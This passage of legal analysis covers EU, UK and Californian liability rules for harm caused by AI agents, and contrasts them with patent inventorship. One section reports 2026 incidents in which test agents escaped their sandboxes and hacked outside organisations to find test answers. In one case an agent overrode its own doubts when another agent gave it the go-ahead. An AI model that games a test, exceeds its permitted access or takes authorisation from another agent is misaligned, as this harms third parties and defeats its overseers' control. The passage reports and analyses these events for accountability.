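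In the Law Commission's example of an infant injured by a household robot, the makers took care and so would not be liable in negligence. Under the Directive, however, the parents would only need to show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A robot that injures infants while cleaning surely falls short of that standard.

Manufacturers can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger on the packaging or by disclaiming it in their terms of sale. They have a defence if they prove that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This may allow some of the arguments about unforeseeable behaviour that developers use in negligence cases. But the test is what anyone could have discovered, not what this developer's tests found. It also applies throughout the period in which the manufacturer controls the product, which lasts for as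 long as it can send out updates. The defence may therefore become harder to rely on as knowledge of how AI agents fail improves.

### Help with proof

Victims of AI harm often can't find out what happened inside the system. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union responded with a duty to disclose evidence and several presumptions, which the defendant can try to rebut. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, if necessary in a form people can understand, while protecting trade secrets.

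The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, for instance by not keeping a log that the law requires
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. In very complex cases, a claimant who would still face excessive difficulty after disclosure need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works, or even why it is hard to explain.

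### Who has to pay

The Directive identifies liable firms by their role in selling the product. Most of these roles are listed so that someone inside the EU can pay compensation when the manufacturer is outside it.

| Firm | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, including a firm that sells the product under its own brand or substantially modifies it | Whenever the product is defective |
| Maker of a defective component | When the component made the product defective |
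| Importer | When the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Authorised representative, whom the manufacturer has appointed in writing to carry out specified tasks in the EU | When the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Fulfilment service provider, which stores, packs, addresses or dispatches goods for others | When the manufacturer is outside the EU and there is no importer or representative inside it |
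| Distributor, such as a shop | When no firm listed above can be identified in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request |
| Online platform | On the same terms as a distributor, but only if it looked to an average consumer like the seller or the seller's principal |

If several firms are liable, they are liable jointly, and the one that pays can try to recover the money from the others.

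The rule about distributors is clever because it gives them a good reason to keep records and answer truthfully. A shop that can't say where it bought a product may have to pay for the damage itself.

### The deleted photographs

Suppose Marta, who lives in Zagreb, pays for an AI agent in 2027 and asks it to remove duplicate pictures from her computer. The agent deletes her entire fifteen-year collection and then empties the backup. A specialist recovers most of the pictures for €1,800.

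The Directive covers the destruction of private data, so Marta has a claim. An agent that deletes everything when asked to remove duplicates has obviously malfunctioned, so the court would presume a defect. Lost files are the typical result of such a defect.

The developer, a Californian company, is liable as the manufacturer, but it has no assets in Europe and ignores Marta's letters. She bought the agent from an online shop in Zagreb, so she asks the shop to name a firm in the EU that she can hold liable. Two weeks later the shop replies that it bought its licences from a wholesaler in Rotterdam, which was the first firm to sell the agent in the EU. The wholesaler is therefore the importer and has to pay Marta €1,800, even though it never saw the agent's code and was not careless. It can then pursue the developer. If the shop had not replied within a month, Marta could have claimed the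 money from the shop.

Marta would do worse if she had downloaded the agent from the developer's own website. There would be no importer or distributor, since the developer sold it to her directly, and no fulfilment provider, because nobody packs or posts a download. Unless the developer had a representative in the EU, she would have no one else on the list to claim against and would have to pursue a company in California. The list therefore works better for physical goods than for software sold directly across borders. Member states may set up compensation schemes for people in her position, but they don't have to.

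Even in the first version, Marta might get little compensation for the photographs that the specialist could not recover. The Directive covers her material losses, and old family photographs have hardly any market value. Croatian law determines whether she can also be compensated for her distress. If a second backup had let her restore the pictures for free, she would probably have had no material loss.

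### Losses outside the Directive

Only human beings can claim under the EU's product liability directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or destroyed data. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy, discrimination, property used exclusively for work, or any data used for work. Victims may still claim for these under other laws.

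These exclusions rule out most of the AI harms described so far. Jake Moffatt, who overpaid for a flight because of Air Canada's chatbot, lost only money. The garden centre with 60,000 rose bushes is a business that lost money. The baker lost stock when an AI agent let the pipes freeze, but used that stock only for work. Of the earlier victims, only the injured infant and the patient harmed by a defective diagnostic tool would have a good claim, if they lived in the EU.

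The gap matters especially for AI agents, because much of what people want them to do involves money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan makes the customer bear any losses its AI agent causes. Under the Directive, a firm that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures somebody, but it won't have to replace lost money.

### Adoption by the member states

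A directive requires governments to change their own laws, and each member state had until 9 December 2026 to do so. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

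Some countries have acted since. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Northern Ireland also has to adopt the Directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* points out, although the rest of the United Kingdom does not.

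A directive binds governments, so somebody harmed in a country that has missed the deadline generally can't rely on it to sue a private firm. National courts would have to interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as the law's wording allows. Products on the market before the start date also stay under the old rules, so two people with similar complaints may have different rights for years.

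The Directive is meant to give the same level of protection in every member state, but it allows some variation. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow the defence that science could not have revealed the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed a less demanding test for when a case is difficult enough that the court should help the claimant, though it isn't clear that the Directive permits this.

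### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a second law for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim had shown that the defendant was careless, courts could also, in certain cases, have presumed that the carelessness affected what the system did, as long as that link was reasonably likely.

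Businesses as well as consumers could have used the proposed rules, and national law would have determined which kinds of loss were covered. Suppose the baker's flood happened in Lisbon, and the property company had ignored an instruction to monitor its heating agent in cold weather. The baker can't use the Product Liability Directive, because the stock was for work. The proposal would still have required the baker to prove that the company was careless, so it wouldn't have helped if everyone had been careful. Once the baker had proved carelessness, a court might have presumed that the lack of monitoring led to the agent's decision.

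The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. In October 2026, when members of the European Parliament asked for the proposal to be brought back, Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave a more practical reason for the withdrawal. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports him as saying that national governments had been very reluctant and that nobody expected an agreement soon. He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already covered some of the same issues.

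The AI Act lets authorities fine firms, but Brando Benifei, one of its lead negotiators, objects that fines don't compensate victims. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Liability at those stages has become a practical question since *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) and others reported incidents in which agents reached outside organisations during tests.

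### A representative and an overseer

The AI Act regulates AI systems before they cause harm. Two of its duties resemble rules requiring someone to answer for an AI system, but neither makes that person compensate victims.

Developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it in writing. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the text of this duty for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots and agents. The rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to CMS, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. GDPRLocal's *Article 54* notes that open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risks. The European Commission's *Article 22* sets out a similar duty for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or control medical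 devices.

The second duty falls on the deployer of a high-risk system. Under the official text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign human oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. The overseer must therefore be a human being, not a company. A hospital that gave the job to an untrained receptionist would break the rule even if it named the receptionist on every document. The Act doesn't make the overseer personally liable to a patient.

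Neither duty applies to high-risk systems yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

The representative may matter more for liability than the AI Act suggests, because the Product Liability Directive makes a foreign manufacturer's authorised representative liable for defects. Suppose Marta downloaded her agent directly from a small Californian developer, and it ran on a general-purpose model from a large American lab. If she could show that the model was the defective component, she could probably claim compensation from the lab's representative in the EU. No court has ruled on this. Firms that offer to act as representatives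 will presumably want the labs to cover the cost.

### Britain's self-driving cars

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than the European laws by requiring a particular firm to accept responsibility for a vehicle before it is allowed on the road. The Act grew out of work by the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart and applies in England, Wales and Scotland.

The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. The Act requires safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", in practice probably the carmaker or the software developer. This firm must be of good repute, in good financial standing and capable of meeting its obligations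 competently. It is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle still meets the test for self-driving, including after software updates.

Some vehicles will drive themselves for part of a journey, with someone in the driving seat who can take over. The Act calls that person the "user-in-charge" and protects them from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light while the user-in-charge is reading, they have committed no offence. The protection ends if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed. They are still responsible for matters such as insurance. For vehicles that need nobody in the driving seat, such as robotaxis, a licensed operator must oversee journeys.

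Suppose an authorised car is driving itself on a motorway when it hits a broken-down van and injures the van's driver. Under an earlier Act, from 2018, the car's insurer has to compensate the injured driver, who doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the carmaker. The regulator can fine the firm designated as the self-driving entity, require it to fix the problem, or suspend the authorisation. The person in the driving seat isn't penalised for the crash.

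Parliament made the firm responsible for how the vehicle drives, and made individuals responsible only for their own honesty and diligence in supplying safety information. Regulations can require the firm to nominate an individual to be responsible for what it tells the regulator. If the firm gives false safety information or withholds safety information, the nominated individual can be guilty of an offence along with the firm, unless that individual took proper precautions. Senior managers who agreed to the deception can also be guilty. If the deception leads to a death or serious injury, the maximum sentence is 14 years in prison.

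The Act became law in May 2024, but the authorisation scheme needs detailed regulations before it can operate. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it would put the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027, and that firms could pilot driverless taxi- and bus-like services from spring 2026 under a separate permit system. On that timetable, no firm can become an authorised self-driving entity before 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly the government will apply the tests of repute, finance and competence.

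### What a patent form doesn't ask

The British patent office doesn't check who a named inventor is, or whether that person is honest, competent or able to pay for an accident, because the inventorship form only records who had the idea.

The Automated Vehicles Act tests for honesty, competence and financial means because the self-driving entity has to keep the car safe for years, which it can't do if it runs out of money or competent engineers. The Product Liability Directive has no entry test, so a liable importer may turn out to be insolvent. But the directive gives manufacturers a reason to look after products following the sale, because they can be liable for failing to supply a safety update. An inventor has no such continuing responsibility for the invention.

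The laws also differ from the DABUS rulings in how they pick the responsible party. The same Directive makes both kettle manufacturers and AI developers liable, and their liability does not depend on whether the product is a legal person. The EU chose manufacturers and importers because they profit from products, can influence their safety and are easier for victims to reach. A legislature could make a firm answer for an AI agent for the same reasons, even if the agent had legal personality.

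### Costs, small developers and free software

Opponents argue that Europe already regulates AI too heavily. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament, warned in October 2026 that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones. But the Product Liability Directive applies to everything sold in the EU, wherever its maker is based, so it gives foreign firms no direct advantage in that market. If anything, the rules on importers and representatives stop a foreign developer from undercutting European rivals by being hard to sue.

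The objection is stronger for small firms. Januschewsky, who is about to test an email app built with an AI coding tool, thinks the new liability matters more than the AI Act to small businesses that make their own software. A large company can insure itself or absorb a claim, but one bad update could ruin a sole trader. The Directive sets no upper limit on liability and doesn't let member states add one.

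The Directive gives small software firms some relief. If a larger manufacturer builds their software into its product, the two can agree that the larger firm won't try to recover compensation from the smaller one. This doesn't help a developer who sells an app directly to the public, and the victim can still sue the small firm despite such an agreement. The rules are this strict because a person's files are equally lost whether a sole trader or a multinational deleted them. The strictness would be easier to defend if affordable insurance were available, and the EU plans to look at the availability of insurance when it reviews the Directive.

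Britain's test of financial standing could keep small developers out of the self-driving market. A start-up could still enter by supplying its software to an established carmaker that becomes the authorised entity. The start-up would lose some independence, but a firm that can't afford a recall probably shouldn't be the only one responsible for a fleet of cars.

Volunteers who write free software may stop sharing it if they have to pay for its defects. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union therefore exempted free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity from product liability. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for the software's defects and the volunteers are not. Software supplied in exchange for personal data generally counts as commercial, even if the user pays no money.

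The exemption is sensible, but it leaves a gap that will grow as free AI agents become more capable. If Marta had used an agent that a hobbyist gave away online, no firm on the list would have been liable to her. She could still have sued the hobbyist under ordinary Croatian law, but would probably have had to prove that the hobbyist was careless.

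## AI agents that attacked outside systems: finding who answers

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. Nobody at either company had told the agents to attack those organisations, but it was soon clear which companies had to answer for the attacks because both had come forward. Finding an answerable party is much harder when nobody admits to running the agent.

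### The disclosures

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face had stopped the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but didn't know who was behind it or whether the agent used a commercial model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run.

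OpenAI identified the agents as its own five days later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents, and they linked them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and went public on 21 July. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards and had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

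In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that, besides attacking Hugging Face, the agents had used four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of another, unnamed service.

The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations, starting in April. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. Anthropic tried to notify all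 three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published the report.

Neither company has announced compensation for the victims. Anthropic said it was helping the organisations it had reached to repair the damage, and OpenAI helped Hugging Face investigate and gave it access to a programme for cyber defenders. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million and the agents' records, but did not sue. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reports that the money would take the form of computing power for cyber defence across Hugging Face's community, and that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. Delangue's demand was therefore closer to a public appeal than to a claim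 for damages.

### Why the operator was easy to find

When an AI agent causes harm, the injured party may have to choose between holding the model's developer responsible and holding the company that used it responsible. OpenAI was both developer and user, having built the models, set them the test and run them on its own systems, so there was no customer to share the blame. Its records were also detailed enough to connect the agents with the intrusion.

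Anthropic's case is slightly more complicated, because an outside firm, Irregular, supplied the test environments. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two firms. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which promises repairs without admitting liability. A court could still divide the blame, but the victims know the names of both firms.

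Anthropic also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to do what people intend. This explanation is more reassuring for anyone worried about what Claude wants, but it is also more useful to a victim suing in negligence, because it attributes the mistake to how people set up the test. OpenAI has published a similar account of its own tests. It had not applied its monitoring system to them, and found afterwards that the current version would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Without that disclosure, a claimant would have had to pay an expert to establish that the system would have given this warning.

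Finding the operator had little to do with the law on AI. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it because OpenAI checked its own systems. If Anthropic had not gone through its old test runs, two of the organisations would probably never have known that anything had happened, so no liability rule would have helped them.

### Lawsuits in California

Knowing which company ran the agents doesn't settle which laws it broke, if any. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that LASST relies on a Californian law against knowingly accessing a computer, or causing someone to access it,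 without permission. LASST also cites section 1714.46, the state's ban on arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Section 1714.46 may help LASST less than it hopes. It bars OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defence, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI can deny that anyone there knew about the intrusion without mentioning autonomy.

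LASST could point to the early warnings. OpenAI admits that one of its teams saw an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May. Axios reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff traced it to the agents but decided the test could continue. This is good evidence of carelessness, but weaker evidence that OpenAI knew its agents were breaking into Hugging Face, which happened two weeks later. The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

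California's own lawsuit, filed on 16 November, avoids some of these problems. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, and wants the court to impose civil penalties and order changes to OpenAI's business practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators the details. OpenAI objects that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Any penalties would go to public funds, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

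### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Its AI Office, which enforces those rules, has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

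On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales.

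The companies may have a good defence under the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both companies' incidents because they happened during tests. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The purpose of the exemption seems to favour the Commission. It makes sense to exempt an experiment while it stays in the laboratory, but not once it has reached someone else's database. The wording helps the Commission less, because the Act withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", which presumably means a planned trial, and nobody planned these attacks. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Anthropic's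 incidents involved another internal model and also Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, which it has released. The exemption might therefore cover only some of the tests, depending on which models were on the market at the time.

Making a company explain the attack may be easier than fining the company for it. The Next Web quotes Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complaining that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined solely for refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers.

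### An agent that nobody admits to running

Suppose an AI agent hacks into a dental clinic's computers in Leeds and wipes the appointment system, and the damage costs the clinic £60,000. The agent uses an open-weight model on servers that somebody rented with a stolen credit card.

Open-weight models are already good enough for serious security work. When commercial models refused to process the evidence of the July attack, Hugging Face analysed it with an open-weight model on its own machines. No outside company could see what it was doing, and that privacy would benefit the clinic's attacker as much as it benefited Hugging Face. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities of the agents in its incident.

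The clinic can't find whoever set the agent on it. That operator is already plainly liable, so a new statute making operators responsible for their agents wouldn't help. The model's developer is easy to find, but it published a general-purpose model and had nothing to do with the attack, so an English court would probably treat it like the maker of a knife used in a stabbing. The hosting company can identify the card that paid for the servers, but the cardholder is another victim.

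Hugging Face was in a similar position until OpenAI came forward. The agents had also used other people's login credentials, so a list of the accounts involved could have pointed to innocent users.

### Identifiers, registers and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) argues that agents should carry identifiers and that someone should log their activity. A government could also keep a register of the people and firms that operate agents, as it does for cars and companies. All three measures are meant to connect an action with a principal, the person or firm the agent acts for.

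| Measure | What it records | Who checks it | If the name is false | If the operator can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which agent is acting, who supplied it and for whom | The website or other agent it deals with | The trail stops at whoever issued the identifier | It doesn't help |
| Register of operators | The operator's name and address, and perhaps its insurance | A public registrar | The victim finds a stranger or an empty company | An insurer pays, if the law requires insurance |
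| Activity log | Instructions, decisions, actions and their effects | The operator, and later an auditor or court | The log shows what happened but names the wrong person | It may reveal someone else who was at fault |

An identifier could be a digital certificate stating which company an AI agent acts for. For a travel company's booking agent, the agent's supplier would issue the certificate, and a hotel's website would check the supplier's electronic signature on it before accepting a booking. If the agent reserved 40 rooms by mistake, the hotel would know whom to call. The signature proves that the supplier issued the certificate and that nobody has altered it, but not that the supplier checked the travel company's identity.

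Identifiers are useful mainly for agents that need other people's cooperation. The hotel can turn away an agent without a certificate, but that check wouldn't have stopped the clinic's attacker, which never asked to be let in.

A register has a similar weakness, since criminals won't sign up. It could still help with careless operators if the registrar checks the entries. The British patent office refused to accept DABUS as an inventor, but the office's barrister told the Supreme Court that it doesn't check whether a person named as the inventor exists. Operators could easily enter invented names in a register run that way. Even a genuine name may not be enough for a victim to recover the money. If the clinic traced the agent to a registered company with £200 in the bank, it would still be £59,800 short.

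Compulsory insurance would solve that problem, and British motorists already have to buy it. Their insurers also fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund for AI agents could pay the clinic even if nobody found the attacker. But nobody would have explained the attack or faced punishment for it, and careful operators would pay for reckless ones.

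It also matters whose name goes on the register. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Agentic AI*, warn that users may take the blame for agents they barely understand or control. They call this a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. If the register listed only users, a shopkeeper who had switched on a defective ordering agent would be the obvious person to sue. Listing the developer as well would make this less likely.

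Logs helped most in the 2026 incidents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a record that runs from the source data through each decision and action to its effects, with an entry whenever one agent hands work to another. Such handoffs mattered at OpenAI, where agents meant to work separately had begun exchanging messages. One agent paused because it doubted that it should attack Hugging Face's systems. Another agent told it to go ahead, and it treated that message as authorisation and continued.

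Both agents were OpenAI's, so the exchange did not change who was responsible. If they had belonged to two different customers, the log would have recorded an approval that neither customer had given. A court would have had to decide whether to blame the customer whose agent gave the order, the customer whose agent followed it, or the developer that had trained both agents to trust so readily.

An operator's log also helps only if the operator keeps it and shares it. Hugging Face had its own record of more than 17,000 events, which showed what the intruder had done but not who was running it. OpenAI had that information. An operator can delete its logs or, as California says OpenAI did, decline to share the details. EU product liability law addresses this by presuming a defect when a firm fails to keep a log that the law requires, but the victim must first find the firm.

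### Official guidance

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and treats people as ultimately accountable for what their agents do. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, decide which actions need human approval, test and monitor the agent, and tell users enough to use it responsibly. If the clinic had its own agent for booking appointments, it might let the agent move a patient's appointment to another day but require the practice manager's approval before the agent deleted any records.

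The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, took a similar position in a report on agentic AI the same month. It said organisations remain responsible for complying with data protection law when they develop or use agents.

This is sensible advice for firms that want to behave well, and it sets out who inside the firm should do what, which a register can't. But putting someone in charge isn't enough. OpenAI had staff on call when the June alert came in, and they let the test continue. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know what another team had seen the agents doing in May. OpenAI has since set clearer rules about who can stop a test. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

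## Where inventorship and liability differ

After the attacks of July 2026, people wanted to know who had run the agents, whereas the patent offices in the DABUS cases wanted to know who had invented a container. The same agent can raise both questions, and the answers can differ.

### The valve and the server

Suppose Owen is an engineer at a Sheffield company whose garden pumps rattle. On Friday evening he asks an AI agent to design a quieter valve and test it in simulation. He gives it internet access to look up materials and goes home. By morning the agent has designed a valve with a spiral groove that nobody has used before.

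To speed up the simulations, the agent had also logged in to a poorly protected server in Swansea. It belongs to Carys, who hosts websites for small shops and has never heard of the company. The agent ran the server so hard that it overheated and burned out. A new one costs Carys £3,000, and she loses another £6,000 in business while she waits for it.

Whether Owen invented the valve is unclear, because no British court has decided how much a person must contribute when an AI system does most of the work. If he names himself on the form without further explanation, the patent office will accept it, and the company, as his employer, can own the patent. If he attaches a note saying that the agent devised the groove by itself, the application will fail, as Thaler's did. Owen's claim is weaker under American law, because he supplied a goal but no solution. He would probably qualify as the inventor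 under German law.

Carys can't sue the agent, and the company isn't vicariously liable for it. But HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* explains that an employer can be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. Carys would argue that Owen should not have left an agent running all night with unrestricted internet access. Because the 2026 attacks made the news, the company would struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable.

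Because the agent physically ruined Carys's server, she can claim for the server and for the income she lost as a result. HSF Kramer notes that for purely economic harm, English negligence law requires a special relationship in which one party has assumed responsibility to the other. Carys has no relationship with the company, so if the agent had only slowed the server down and cost her the same £6,000, she would probably get nothing.

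She would have to prove carelessness, because Britain's product liability statute probably doesn't cover standalone software and in practice lets only consumers claim for damaged property. She would also find it hard to sue the developer of the agent's underlying model, because the victim could have been anyone with a computer, and A&O Shearman points out that English courts are very reluctant to find a duty of care towards an indeterminate class of people.

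The company would reply that Carys had never changed the server's default password. Her carelessness can reduce her damages but not eliminate them, as Pinsent Masons reports. If the court put a fifth of the blame on her, she would receive £7,200.

The company may find it awkward to argue both cases. For the patent, it would like to show that Owen directed the agent closely, but against Carys it would prefer to say that he couldn't have known what the agent was doing. Both could be true, since someone can work out every detail of a valve without knowing which computer is running the simulations. But the agent's log is evidence in both disputes, and it would hurt the company in both if it showed that Owen typed two sentences at six o'clock and came back at nine the next morning.

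### Seven differences

| | Inventorship | Liability for harm |
|---|---|---|
| What the person receives | A right to credit and, unless someone else takes priority, to the patent | A duty to pay, or a penalty |
| The test | Devising the invention | Usually duty, fault and causation; sometimes control, or a role in selling a defective product |
| Who qualifies | Human beings only, almost everywhere | Any legal person |
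| How many can share it | Everyone who contributed enough to the invention | Everyone who meets the test, often with each liable for the whole loss |
| How long it lasts | Up to 20 years from filing for most patents | Until the deadline for suing, in English negligence generally six years from the damage, or three for personal injury |
| Who checks | Mainly rivals and, in the United States, firms accused of infringement | The victim and the court, and sometimes a regulator |
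| What follows if no one qualifies | No patent, and anyone may use the idea | The victim bears the loss |

People compete to be named as inventors because inventorship carries rights, but they avoid being held liable for harm. If the valve sells well, Owen's colleagues may claim to have suggested a groove, but nobody will volunteer to have burned out the server. A rule about inventors therefore has to deal with people who claim too much credit, while a rule about harm has to deal with people who try to escape responsibility.

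The tests also differ in what a person must have thought. An inventor must have had a particular idea, while a careless person may be liable because they failed to think about a risk, as when Owen never considered what the agent might do with internet access. Evidence about who thought of the groove therefore doesn't help establish who should have restricted the agent.

Only human beings qualify as inventors, but a company can pay damages for harm caused by a server, and it usually has more money and insurance than its employees do.

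Inventorship and liability can both be shared. An extra inventor may want part of the patent, which gives the others a reason to leave that person out. Carys, by contrast, benefits from an extra liable party, because she could collect her full £7,200 from whichever one was able to pay.

An inventor's work is finished once the invention exists, even though the patent may run for 20 years. Liability can start much later. If a pump valve bursts in its twelfth year and injures a gardener, the gardener normally has three years to sue, counted from the injury or from when the gardener could first have known of the claim. The manufacturer may have stopped making pumps by then.

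Mistakes about names also come to light differently. An employee whom the company wrongly names as an inventor may be pleased, so the error can stand for years. Someone whom Carys wrongly sues will object at once, and a court will examine the evidence before anybody has to pay. But Carys will find it hard to get that far, because the company holds most of the evidence.

### When nobody qualifies

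If Owen admits he contributed nothing to the groove, the valve has no inventor in law, and any pump maker that learns of it may copy it. If the company also took every reasonable precaution with the agent, nobody is liable for the server, so Carys bears the £9,000 loss.

The company is disappointed about the patent, but it has lost only the chance to stop others from using an idea, and its competitors and their customers gain. There may be wider harm if firms invest less in inventive machines or keep what the machines produce secret. Secrecy might work for a manufacturing process, but it wouldn't work well for a pump that anyone can take apart. Carys's loss is certain and falls on her alone, while these wider harms are uncertain and shared by many people.

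So the case for having an answerable party is stronger in liability than in patents, but that doesn't mean there must always be one. If lightning had destroyed the server, Carys would be equally badly off and nobody would owe her anything. The agent differs from lightning because a company chose to run it, expected to profit from it and could have insured against the damage. Those are good reasons to make the company pay even if it was careful, and they would be just as good if patent law allowed machines to be inventors.

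Carys's own insurance or a public fund could also compensate her, but only an answerable party would have to explain the damage and would have a reason to restrict the next agent.

Choosing the wrong person is also worse in liability than in inventorship. If the patent office wrongly accepts Owen as the inventor, the company gets an undeserved monopoly on a valve. If a court made Owen pay merely because it needed someone to hold liable, he could lose his savings over something he couldn't have prevented.

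### Four ways to use the rulings

The DABUS rulings would not bind an English judge in Carys's case. English judges have to follow the Supreme Court on the points that decided a case. In Thaler's case, those points were the meaning of "inventor" in the Patents Act 1977 and who may be granted a patent under it. Neither matters to a claim about a burned-out server. The foreign rulings would not bind an English court whatever they decided.

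An argument by analogy is easier to make, since a judge can extend a decision if its reasons fit the new facts. But here the analogy helps the company. The Supreme Court accepted that, on Thaler's facts, no one was entitled to the patents. A judge who treated harm the same way would accept that no one was liable and dismiss Carys's claim.

Carys's lawyer could find better analogies than DABUS in existing liability rules. Soh's *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* lists several that make one party answer for what another does. A landlord can be responsible for a tenant's nuisance, and an animal's keeper can be liable if it bites someone.

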